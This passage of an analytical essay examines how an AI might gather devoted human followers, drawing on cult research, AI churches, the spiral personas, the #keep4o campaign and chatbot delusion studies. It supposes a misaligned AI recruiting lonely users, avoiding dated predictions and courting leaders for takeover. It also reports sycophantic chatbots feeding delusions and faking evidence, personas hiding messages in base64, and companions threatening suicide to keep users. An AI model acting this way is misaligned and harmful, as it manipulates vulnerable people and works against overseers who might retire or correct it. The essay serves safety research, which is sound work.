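| A bond with a member | They liked someone in the group before they believed its message |
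| Weak ties outside | Nobody close to them knew enough, or cared enough, to object |
| Intensive contact | They saw committed members every day, usually by living with them |

Recruits usually formed bonds with members before they accepted the group's beliefs. Miss Lee herself had lived in the founder's house and enjoyed his company while she still couldn't agree with his message intellectually. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Personal ties could also lead people to leave. One newly married student left in tears because his wife was unhappy with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

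Daily contact led people who already agreed with the group to start working for it. Several of Miss Lee's early converts accepted her teaching for months but did little about it. They committed their time and money only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from where two others lived. When one wavered, another was there to persuade them to continue.

Lofland and Stark's model fitted all 15 converts for whom they had full information, but this is a weak test because they built the model by studying the same group. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) found little support for the model as a whole in an American Buddhist movement. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies and found that several of the model's conditions applied only to some types of group. Both papers identify bonds with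 members and intensive contact as the important parts of the model.

### Why followers obey a leader

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, distinguished three reasons people accept authority: tradition, legal rules that give someone an office, and the belief that a particular person has extraordinary gifts. He called the last kind "charismatic authority". It lets a leader with no office or inherited position demand things that no employer could.

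Weber thought charisma was unstable because it exists only while followers recognise it. Followers may abandon a prophet if his miracles stop or their suffering continues. The leader's death causes another crisis, which a group can survive only by finding a successor or turning personal loyalty into rules and offices.

### Do cults brainwash people?

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how the public then became more willing to believe that cults controlled their members' minds. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith.

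The brainwashing theory drew on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's 1961 study of people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. Lifton described how those in charge controlled what people heard, demanded confessions, and replaced argument with jargon. The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that cults could do something similar without imprisoning recruits, by hiding their aims at first, cutting recruits off from other opinions, and gradually making them more dependent.

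For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker tested the theory's claims about recruitment by following more than 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that 90% did not join, and that most who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), citing her book, reported that about 4% of attendees were full-time members after two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had similar results.

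So of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined and 40 stayed. That turnover kept the church small. A group's long-run size is roughly the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay, so 100 recruits a year who stay 18 months on average can sustain only 150 members. Barker put the church's British membership at just under 150, at a time when many people believed it was in the tens of thousands.

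Defenders of the brainwashing theory reply that a method can be powerful without working on everyone. They also find it remarkable that 4% of people would devote their lives to a church after a short workshop. But the people at the workshop had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church, so the rate among the general public would be far lower.

The psychologist Dick Anthony, another critic, argued that even the Chinese prisons mostly produced outward compliance, not lasting belief. Weekend lectures probably wouldn't work better. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that brainwashing is a convenient explanation for nearly everyone, because it absolves the convert and the family and leaves only the group to blame. This explains why the theory is popular but doesn't show that it is false.

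The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Barker found that supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemn their old groups more harshly than people who left of their own accord. Barker herself needed the church's permission to study it, although she insisted on independent funding and a full membership list from which to sample at random.

In the 1980s, Singer chaired a task force on the subject for the American Psychological Association. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, recorded that members of the responsible board initially had views ranging from positive to mixed. The board rejected the task force's report in May 1987, after two outside experts and two board members had reviewed it. The American Psychological Association's memo announcing the rejection, *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), said the report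 lacked "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach".

The board rejected Singer's case but added that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the wider question. Critics of the theory have often cited the rejection as an official finding that brainwashing is unscientific, but *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes that reading.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offered a partial resolution by arguing that brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members rather than to recruit them. Barker's figures are strong evidence against an irresistible recruitment technique, but weaker evidence about what happens to the few who stay for years. Those few would matter most to an AI looking for committed helpers.

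### Why members stay

Leaving gets harder as members give up the things they would return to. Miss Lee's converts lived together, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their free time recruiting. Someone who has sold a house, quit a career and quarrelled with their parents may stay after their belief weakens. Barker noticed during her fieldwork that members could hardly discuss doubts with anyone, because they saw outsiders as satanic and other members might report a doubter to the leaders.

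Jonestown, a settlement in a jungle, was an extreme case of isolation. The deaths there are a poor measure of devotion, because nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, the babies were killed first, and several people were shot as they tried to escape.

The best-known account of how belief survives a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group. According to the book, when nothing happened, Martin announced that the group's goodness had prevented the flood, and followers who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance,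 the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. Winning converts would ease this discomfort by making the belief seem more credible.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) challenges this account using Festinger's newly opened papers, which show that the group was recruiting before the flood was due. Its members had written to magazines, planned a book and pressed their message on visiting teenagers. The group also dissolved soon after the prophecy failed, and Martin's later teachings never mention it.

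The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message saying the flood had been called off only after he returned and declared that his doubts had gone. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

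Kelly's evidence makes the book nearly worthless as proof that failure drives groups to recruit harder. His claim that Martin recanted is less convincing. She told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her chief follower said that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both remarks sound at least as much like reinterpreting the prophecy as recanting it. Martin and two of her closest followers also kept believing in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the study's flaws do less damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly thinks.

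Later research suggests that failed prophecies usually destroy groups. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that scholars overestimated survival because groups that last are easier to find and study. Groups that base their predictions on an accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than those that rely on a leader's own revelations. An AI's followers would be more like the second kind of group, so it could lose many of them after one spectacular error. It could reduce that risk by never giving dates for its predictions.

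### What a small group can do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that Shoko Asahara built up from a yoga class in the 1980s, was bad at mass persuasion. In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. But by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, and more than 1,000 of them had left their families and given it their property.

Some of these recruits were scientists and doctors from leading universities. Aum offered them laboratories, money, high rank and a religious purpose their careers had not given them. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, left a steel company and rose to run the group's "ministry" of science. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days later and arrested Asahara that May.

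Aum could do enormous harm with a few dozen skilled members, but this brought it no closer to ruling Japan. An AI that had the expertise itself might not need to recruit scientists. It would still need people to rent buildings, move equipment and keep quiet, and Aum found such people even though voters overwhelmingly rejected it.

Scientology's Operation Snow White used devoted members for espionage. In the 1970s the church's Guardian's Office set out to find and remove unfavourable government files about Scientology. Members took clerical jobs at American agencies, including the tax authority and the Justice Department, and copied thousands of documents. A typist's pass was enough to get them into the building, so they didn't have to persuade any senior official.

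The operation unravelled after the FBI questioned two of its agents in a Washington courthouse in 1976. The church hid one of them, Michael Meisner, for about a year, but he escaped from his guards and told the FBI what he knew. Courts later convicted eleven Scientologists, including the founder's wife. Disciplined members had kept the secret for years, but one defector who knew the details was enough to expose it.

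### If the leader were an AI

As Barnes noted, an AI could give people far more personal attention than human recruiters can. Miss Lee could live in only one house at a time, and members pressed one hesitant woman for 11 months before she moved in with them. But the church's workshop guests also had constant company, and nine in ten still refused to join. An AI could therefore make far more attempts, but each one might not be much more likely to succeed.

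An AI's lack of a body is probably a smaller handicap in winning followers than it seems. Martin's followers stood in her garden waiting for aliens whom none of them had met. Charisma, in Weber's sense, depends on what followers believe about a leader, and an AI could keep proving its gifts by giving them useful help every day. However, Martin's followers had her to speak for the aliens, and they met other believers in her living room.

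The most important thing a chatbot lacks is a ready-made community. Bonds with members and intensive contact are the best-supported factors in research on conversion, and in these cults both came from people who shared meals, money and a home. A chatbot can be a friend, but it can't give its user a place to live, and the user can close the app without facing anyone's disappointment.

An AI could try to build a community by introducing its users to one another. It could pick those who are lonely, have lost a job or have fallen out with their families, since people tell chatbots these things. But members who meet can compare what the AI has told each of them. If the group lost recruits as fast as the Unification Church did, it would soon have more former members than current ones, and any of them could tell outsiders about it. An AI might do better to win over someone who already leads a devoted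 group, although it would then also depend on that leader's loyalty.

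## Are people already devoted to AI systems?

Some people already worship AI, publish manifestos that a chatbot wrote, or mourn retired models. These groups are small, and there is little sign that any AI set out to create them, but one group got OpenAI to bring back a withdrawn model.

### Churches of AI

Way of the Future, the best-known AI church, had almost no congregation. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded it in 2015 to worship a future AI as a god. It never held regular services. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he said he was reviving it with a couple of thousand supporters.

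Theta Noir, an art collective that began around 2020, practices more ritual. Its members chant, make music and films, and await a superintelligent AI they call MENA. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is belief and how much is performance. Both groups look forward to a machine that doesn't exist yet, so they do little for existing AI systems.

AI agents supposedly created the Crustafarian religion. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post. On 30 January a user said on X that his agent had designed a faith while he slept, and that he "woke up to 43 prophets". Fortune (2026) reports that the religion has a scripture called "The Book of Molt" and five tenets, including that "memory is sacred".

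There are good reasons to treat this as mostly a joke. The user put his agent on the network himself, and outsiders can't see what he told it to do there. Shaanan Cohney, a security expert quoted in Refresher, called Moltbook a kind of performance art and doubted that bots would found a religion entirely on their own. The Church of Molt website also advertises an official token, $CRUST, so someone may have stood to profit from the attention.

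The network's size is also misleading. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents after five days but had only about 124,000 posts, so more than nine in ten agents had posted nothing. The church's members are agents that join by running an installation command, so an AI gains no human followers however many join.

### The spiral personas

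In the spring of 2025, a movement appeared on Reddit whose members posted on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware. Many of these members seem to have been sincere. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes reading through hundreds of their accounts, perhaps thousands, and calls the characters "spiral personas" because they often wrote about spirals and "recursion".

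Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them began with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and she suspects that an update OpenAI released on 27 March caused the rise. A typical user reported having "awakened" the AI, then introduced it on Reddit with a long manifesto in its voice. Posts about the user's earlier interests tapered off, and by the summer the AI was writing almost everything the account posted.

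The users also did some work for the personas. They shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are files that let someone recreate a particular persona on another model. They set up websites and discussion groups, wrote manifestos that they hoped would end up in the training data of future models, and campaigned for AI rights. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a text encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and was relieved to find that they called for non-violence and the preservation of life.

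Lopez considers whether the personas are something like friends who want company and rights, parasites that spread at their users' expense, or the clumsy first steps of an AI trying to take over. She thinks unplanned parasitism is the most likely explanation. A persona that gets its user to share seeds will produce more personas like itself, just as a chain letter with instructions to copy it will outlast one without them.

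A commenter on Lopez's post objected that this leaves out the users' reasons. If they believe the AI is a sentient being in trouble, the commenter argued, posting strange texts on its behalf is misguided altruism. The commenter compared her account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that many users are acting out of kindness or curiosity, but also out of an inflated sense of importance that the AI has encouraged. Another commenter pointed out that claims of sentience would spread whether or not they were true.

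The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the AI to have a plan. Lopez sees the personas' similarity as a possible clue to the models' goals, because users with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. But most of those users were talking to the same model, and some had copied the same seeds from the internet, so we should expect similar results.

The number of people involved is also unclear, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and didn't try to estimate how common it was. She reports that heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the users, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much these mattered. Most cases did not involve psychosis. Some users recovered after catching the AI in an obvious lie, and the movement cooled in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.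 A company can easily disrupt a following that depends so heavily on one of its products.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

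OpenAI (2026) said in its later retirement notice that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It gave them two weeks' notice before permanently removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and explained that it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, since free users could no longer choose it. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez uses, about 190,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o every day.

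Far fewer people took part in the protests. Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o* counted roughly 21,000 signatures on the main petition. A smaller one, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196 at one point. A third, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model so that anyone could run it, and noted that Anthropic had promised to preserve its own retired models. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Some users gave up on persuading the company and built imitations, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

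Love for GPT-4o was only one motive for the August protest. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from its first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories. Many users were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away their choice, and posts with this complaint were more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shaped these results.

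In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and likewise found a mixture of attachment, practical complaints and demands about how OpenAI should retire models. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model they discussed. The campaign website *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* reports that 36% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited a trusted relationship, while 18% said that replacements had failed. The attachment extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the model as a friend and "cried all morning" after losing it.

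Campaigners often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across several generations of GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. If so, people may have missed a familiar manner more than an unusually caring one. That would fit a study, reported by Boles in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), in which some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed their companion's personality.

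The protest matters for takeover because these users defended a model its maker considered less safe than GPT-5. OpenAI had already rolled back one GPT-4o update in April 2025 for excessive flattery, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to cause unhealthy emotional reliance. An OpenAI employee later posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." The protest kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months. A similar delay could be dangerous if a company had subtler reasons to distrust a popular model.

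But OpenAI gave up very little by bringing GPT-4o back. It already had the model, and the people asking for it were paying customers. When the company decided to retire GPT-4o six months later, the petitions didn't stop it, and it retired three GPT-5.1 models the following month. A company with clear evidence that a model was dangerous would have much stronger reasons to ignore the model's fans.

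The campaign may have had a longer-lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors, because OpenAI says the feedback led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait that users love can therefore outlast the model that had it. This would help a misaligned AI only if its successors inherited its goals as well as its personality, and nothing about the campaign suggests that they would.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o directed any of this. It could only answer the person talking to it, so it couldn't bring its users together. They found one another through a public hashtag, after news unrelated to the model's own efforts. But the studies of the campaign relied on public posts, so they can't rule out that GPT-4o encouraged some people in private. Lopez worries less about what GPT-4o intended than about what later models will learn from the episode, since their training data will show that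 such a campaign can work.

### Later campaigns and AI rights

The protesters also took their case to governments. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a complaint on Google's developer forum about the treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites a submission by the Keep4o movement to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The complaint applies the movement's arguments to another company's model, but a forum post does not amount to a second mass campaign.

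Other groups campaign on behalf of AI systems in general. The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) grew out of conversations between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and a ChatGPT persona named Maya. It was still a small group in 2025, when Samadi described its leadership as three humans and seven AIs.

Such groups would be more useful to a misaligned AI than the Keep4o campaign, because legal rights could protect it from deletion no matter who owned it. They are also harder to judge, because people can argue for AI rights after thinking carefully about whether AI could suffer, and a sincere argument isn't manipulation just because an AI would benefit from it. Most supporters want AI systems to be treated decently, which is very different from wanting AI to replace humanity.

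### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

Everyone in these movements chose to join, so the movements tell us little about how easily an ordinary person becomes attached to an AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

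The researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a relationship. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Lead of warm over cold versions (points) |
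|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| The chatbot was engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Seeing it as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Believing that AI systems really are conscious | 4.9 |

People enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks passed, yet felt sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less. A month of use did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. The moderately warm version produced more attachment than the warmest one, which seems to have put people off.

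At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which works out to about 28% of people. Much of the 44% may therefore be ordinary politeness. On average, people were also about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the warm ones, so the goodbyes are a poor measure of warmth's effect.

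The increase in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They may have become more attached over the month, or the question may have meant more to them once the end was near.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% wanted their chatbot more over time while liking it less. They had sorted people into four groups by whether each feeling rose or fell, so 23% is about what random ups and downs alone would produce. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. When the warm version also discussed emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11 people.

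*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. The trial fits that conclusion fairly well, since a few minutes a day with a warm chatbot made ordinary people somewhat fonder of it. Participants were asked for a farewell at most, which is far less than the money, careers and families that the cults described earlier asked their members to give up.

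The change in beliefs about consciousness may matter more in the long run. It was small, and most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious. But it concerned AI systems in general, and it didn't appear after a single conversation. Someone who believes that a chatbot can suffer has a reason to help it even if they don't enjoy its company.

### Evidence that a model was cultivating followers

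A clingy chatbot is weak evidence of a plan to recruit human allies, because companies have their own reasons to build clingy chatbots. Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Hiniker blames companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. A model trained to keep people talking could behave this way without any goal beyond the conversation.

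A better sign would be a model that put more effort into the people who could help it most. Researchers could invent pairs of equally lonely and talkative users, one a florist and the other a technician at the data centre where the model runs. The company earns the same subscription from both, so profit would be a poor explanation if the model consistently tried harder to win the technician's loyalty.

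Researchers could also tell a model in some conversations that its developer was about to retire it, and in others that the developer was about to retire an unrelated model. A model that cared about users' feelings might comfort them in both cases. A model that urged users to protest only when it was the one being retired would look much more self-interested, especially if it stopped urging them whenever it thought someone was watching. Even then, it might be imitating the many stories about AIs that fight to stay alive, so the behaviour would have to persist across very different situations to be convincing.

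The most useful evidence about the spiral personas would be the private conversations, which would show whether the model or the user first suggested sharing seeds and moving the persona elsewhere. Lopez found only a few transcripts, and in many of those the user had begun by pasting in a seed that someone else had posted.

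## What do chatbot-fed delusions show about manipulation?

Some people who came to hold wild beliefs while talking to a chatbot have shared their conversations with researchers. Researchers call such a conversation a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a chatbot and its user strengthen the user's false beliefs. These users suffered far more from their new beliefs than anyone in the persuasion experiments did, although nothing suggests that the chatbots were trying to get anything from them.

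### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He had no history of mental illness, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of Brooks's delusion to an ordinary day at home with his eight-year-old son. ChatGPT treated Brooks's ideas as a discovery that could break encryption and power a levitation beam. Brooks had doubts and kept asking whether it was real. Futurism reports that when he asked if he sounded crazy, ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy" and praised him for asking questions that make people uncomfortable.

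The chatbot then gave Brooks false proof of the theory by claiming to have used it to get through high-level security. This implied that the world's computer systems were in danger, so Brooks sent warnings to everybody he could find. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes how he contacted cybersecurity agencies and thought he was under surveillance, while his health, work and family life suffered. He stopped believing the first chatbot only when a second, Google's Gemini, contradicted it.

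Brooks checked what the chatbot told him, as the theory of epistemic vigilance predicts, but for three weeks he mostly did so by asking the chatbot itself, which he had reason to doubt.

### What keeps a spiral going

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is the most likely driver of these delusions. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like replies that agree with them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users of Anthropic's Claude rated conversations more favorably than usual when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions.

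Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That count includes plain summaries of what the user had said, but in 37.5% of messages the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In 18 of the 19 logs, it also presented itself as sentient. Conversations went on more than 50% longer after such a claim, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. These messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since deeply involved users both talk for longer and invite such replies.

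Long conversations make the problem worse, because a chatbot bases each reply on the text so far, including its own earlier mistakes. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used largely the same logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other and themselves. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded fast. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The largest total effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional too. Users therefore tended to start sharp rises in delusional messages, and chatbots kept them going. The method shows only that one kind of message helps predict another, not that it causes it.

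A chatbot's memory could carry a delusional spiral from one conversation to the next, but nobody has measured how much memory matters. As a substitute for memory, one person in the logs restored the chatbot's personality by pasting a message into each new conversation.

### How a careful reasoner can drift

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's flattery can lead a user into delusion even when she updates her beliefs flawlessly.

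In their example, vaccines are safe, but a user is unsure whether they are. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two news items and tells her about one. Each item has a 2/5 chance of being alarming if vaccines are safe and a 3/5 chance if they are dangerous. Alarming items are therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so hearing about one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5, and hearing about a reassuring item divides those odds by 1.5.

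| Alarming items minus reassuring ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

She voices each opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so if she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60% of rounds. Suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks the item that best suits what she has just said. When she sounds worried, it shows her an alarming item if at least one of the two is alarming, which has probability 1 − (3/5 × 3/5), or 64%. When she sounds reassured, it shows her an alarming item only if both are alarming, which has probability 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%.

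At 50% confidence these average 40%, the same as with an honest chatbot that picks at random, and the evidence tends to pull her towards the truth. But as she grows more worried, she says so more often and hears a larger share of alarming items. Once she is more than about 71% confident, most of the items are alarming and the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. Three alarming items in a row at the start are enough to take her past that level. Her only error is to treat the items as a random sample of the news.

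Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of a falsehood when the chatbot was honest, but half did when it flattered them every time and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the problem.

Warning users also helped, but again only partly. When flattery was moderate, even users who knew exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flattered, spiralled more often than they would have with an honest chatbot. They could detect constant flattery. A chatbot limited to true facts did these informed users more harm than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks kept spiralling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of flattery.

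The model shows that spirals can happen without bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that real users reason well. Its user also hears only from the chatbot. If she also heard one randomly chosen item each round from a friend, the tipping point would rise from 71% to about 92%, and she would have to be six alarming items ahead instead of three. That fits Brooks's case, where the belief ended after he got a second opinion.

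### How common are they?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large estimates. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic then examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. A Danish team did the same for nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

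| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a distorted belief or act on it | 0.048% |
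| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use seemed to worsen | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed in any way | 0.07% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that a detector for something this rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its figures also count people who show signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the illness.

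The hospital figures, by contrast, miss patients whose notes don't mention a chatbot and people who never sought treatment. PsyPost reports that 11 of the 38 Danish patients with possible harm had worse delusions. According to Fortune (2026), the same search found 32 cases in which chatbots had eased loneliness. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of patients over three years, while OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% is the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, so neither figure can confirm the other, though Bergson and colleagues think they agree.

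### Cause, trigger or coincidence?

Some of these people would have fallen ill anyway. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. About a tenth of humanity used ChatGPT weekly, so roughly 100,000 of its users would develop such a disorder each year even if the chatbot had no effect. People have long built delusions around new technology such as radio. Besides the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use.

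In other cases, a chatbot may have triggered or worsened an illness in someone already at risk. Bergson and colleagues put 18 of their 28 patients in this group and judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so the first episodes are weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill. The researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbots alone can cause psychosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence can't yet establish that they cause or worsen it.

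Brooks's case is harder to explain this way. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that contrary evidence doesn't change, but Brooks gave up his belief when another chatbot disagreed. He seems less like someone with psychosis than someone badly misled by a confident source. Cases like his matter more for takeover, because an AI wouldn't need to find people who were already ill.

### Newer models and the lawsuits

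*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. In each test, a model read up to 20 messages of the original exchange and wrote the next reply. In the original transcripts, 86% of the chatbots' replies in the relevant conversations showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience. GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, showed such behaviour in 50% of its new ones. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

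Sycophancy fell less. It appeared in about 21% of GPT-5.4's replies, roughly the same as for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship or romantic feeling in 27% of replies, compared with 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

GPT-4o's drop from 86% to 50% is partly due to the researchers picking conversations that had gone badly. But the test left out ChatGPT's memory and most of the earlier conversation. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 points, even after adjusting for how delusional those messages were. Delusional replies could therefore be more common in real use than in the test. OpenAI's own test of an October 2025 update to GPT-5 found that 92% of replies in difficult mental health conversations met the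 company's standards, up from 27% for the previous version. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

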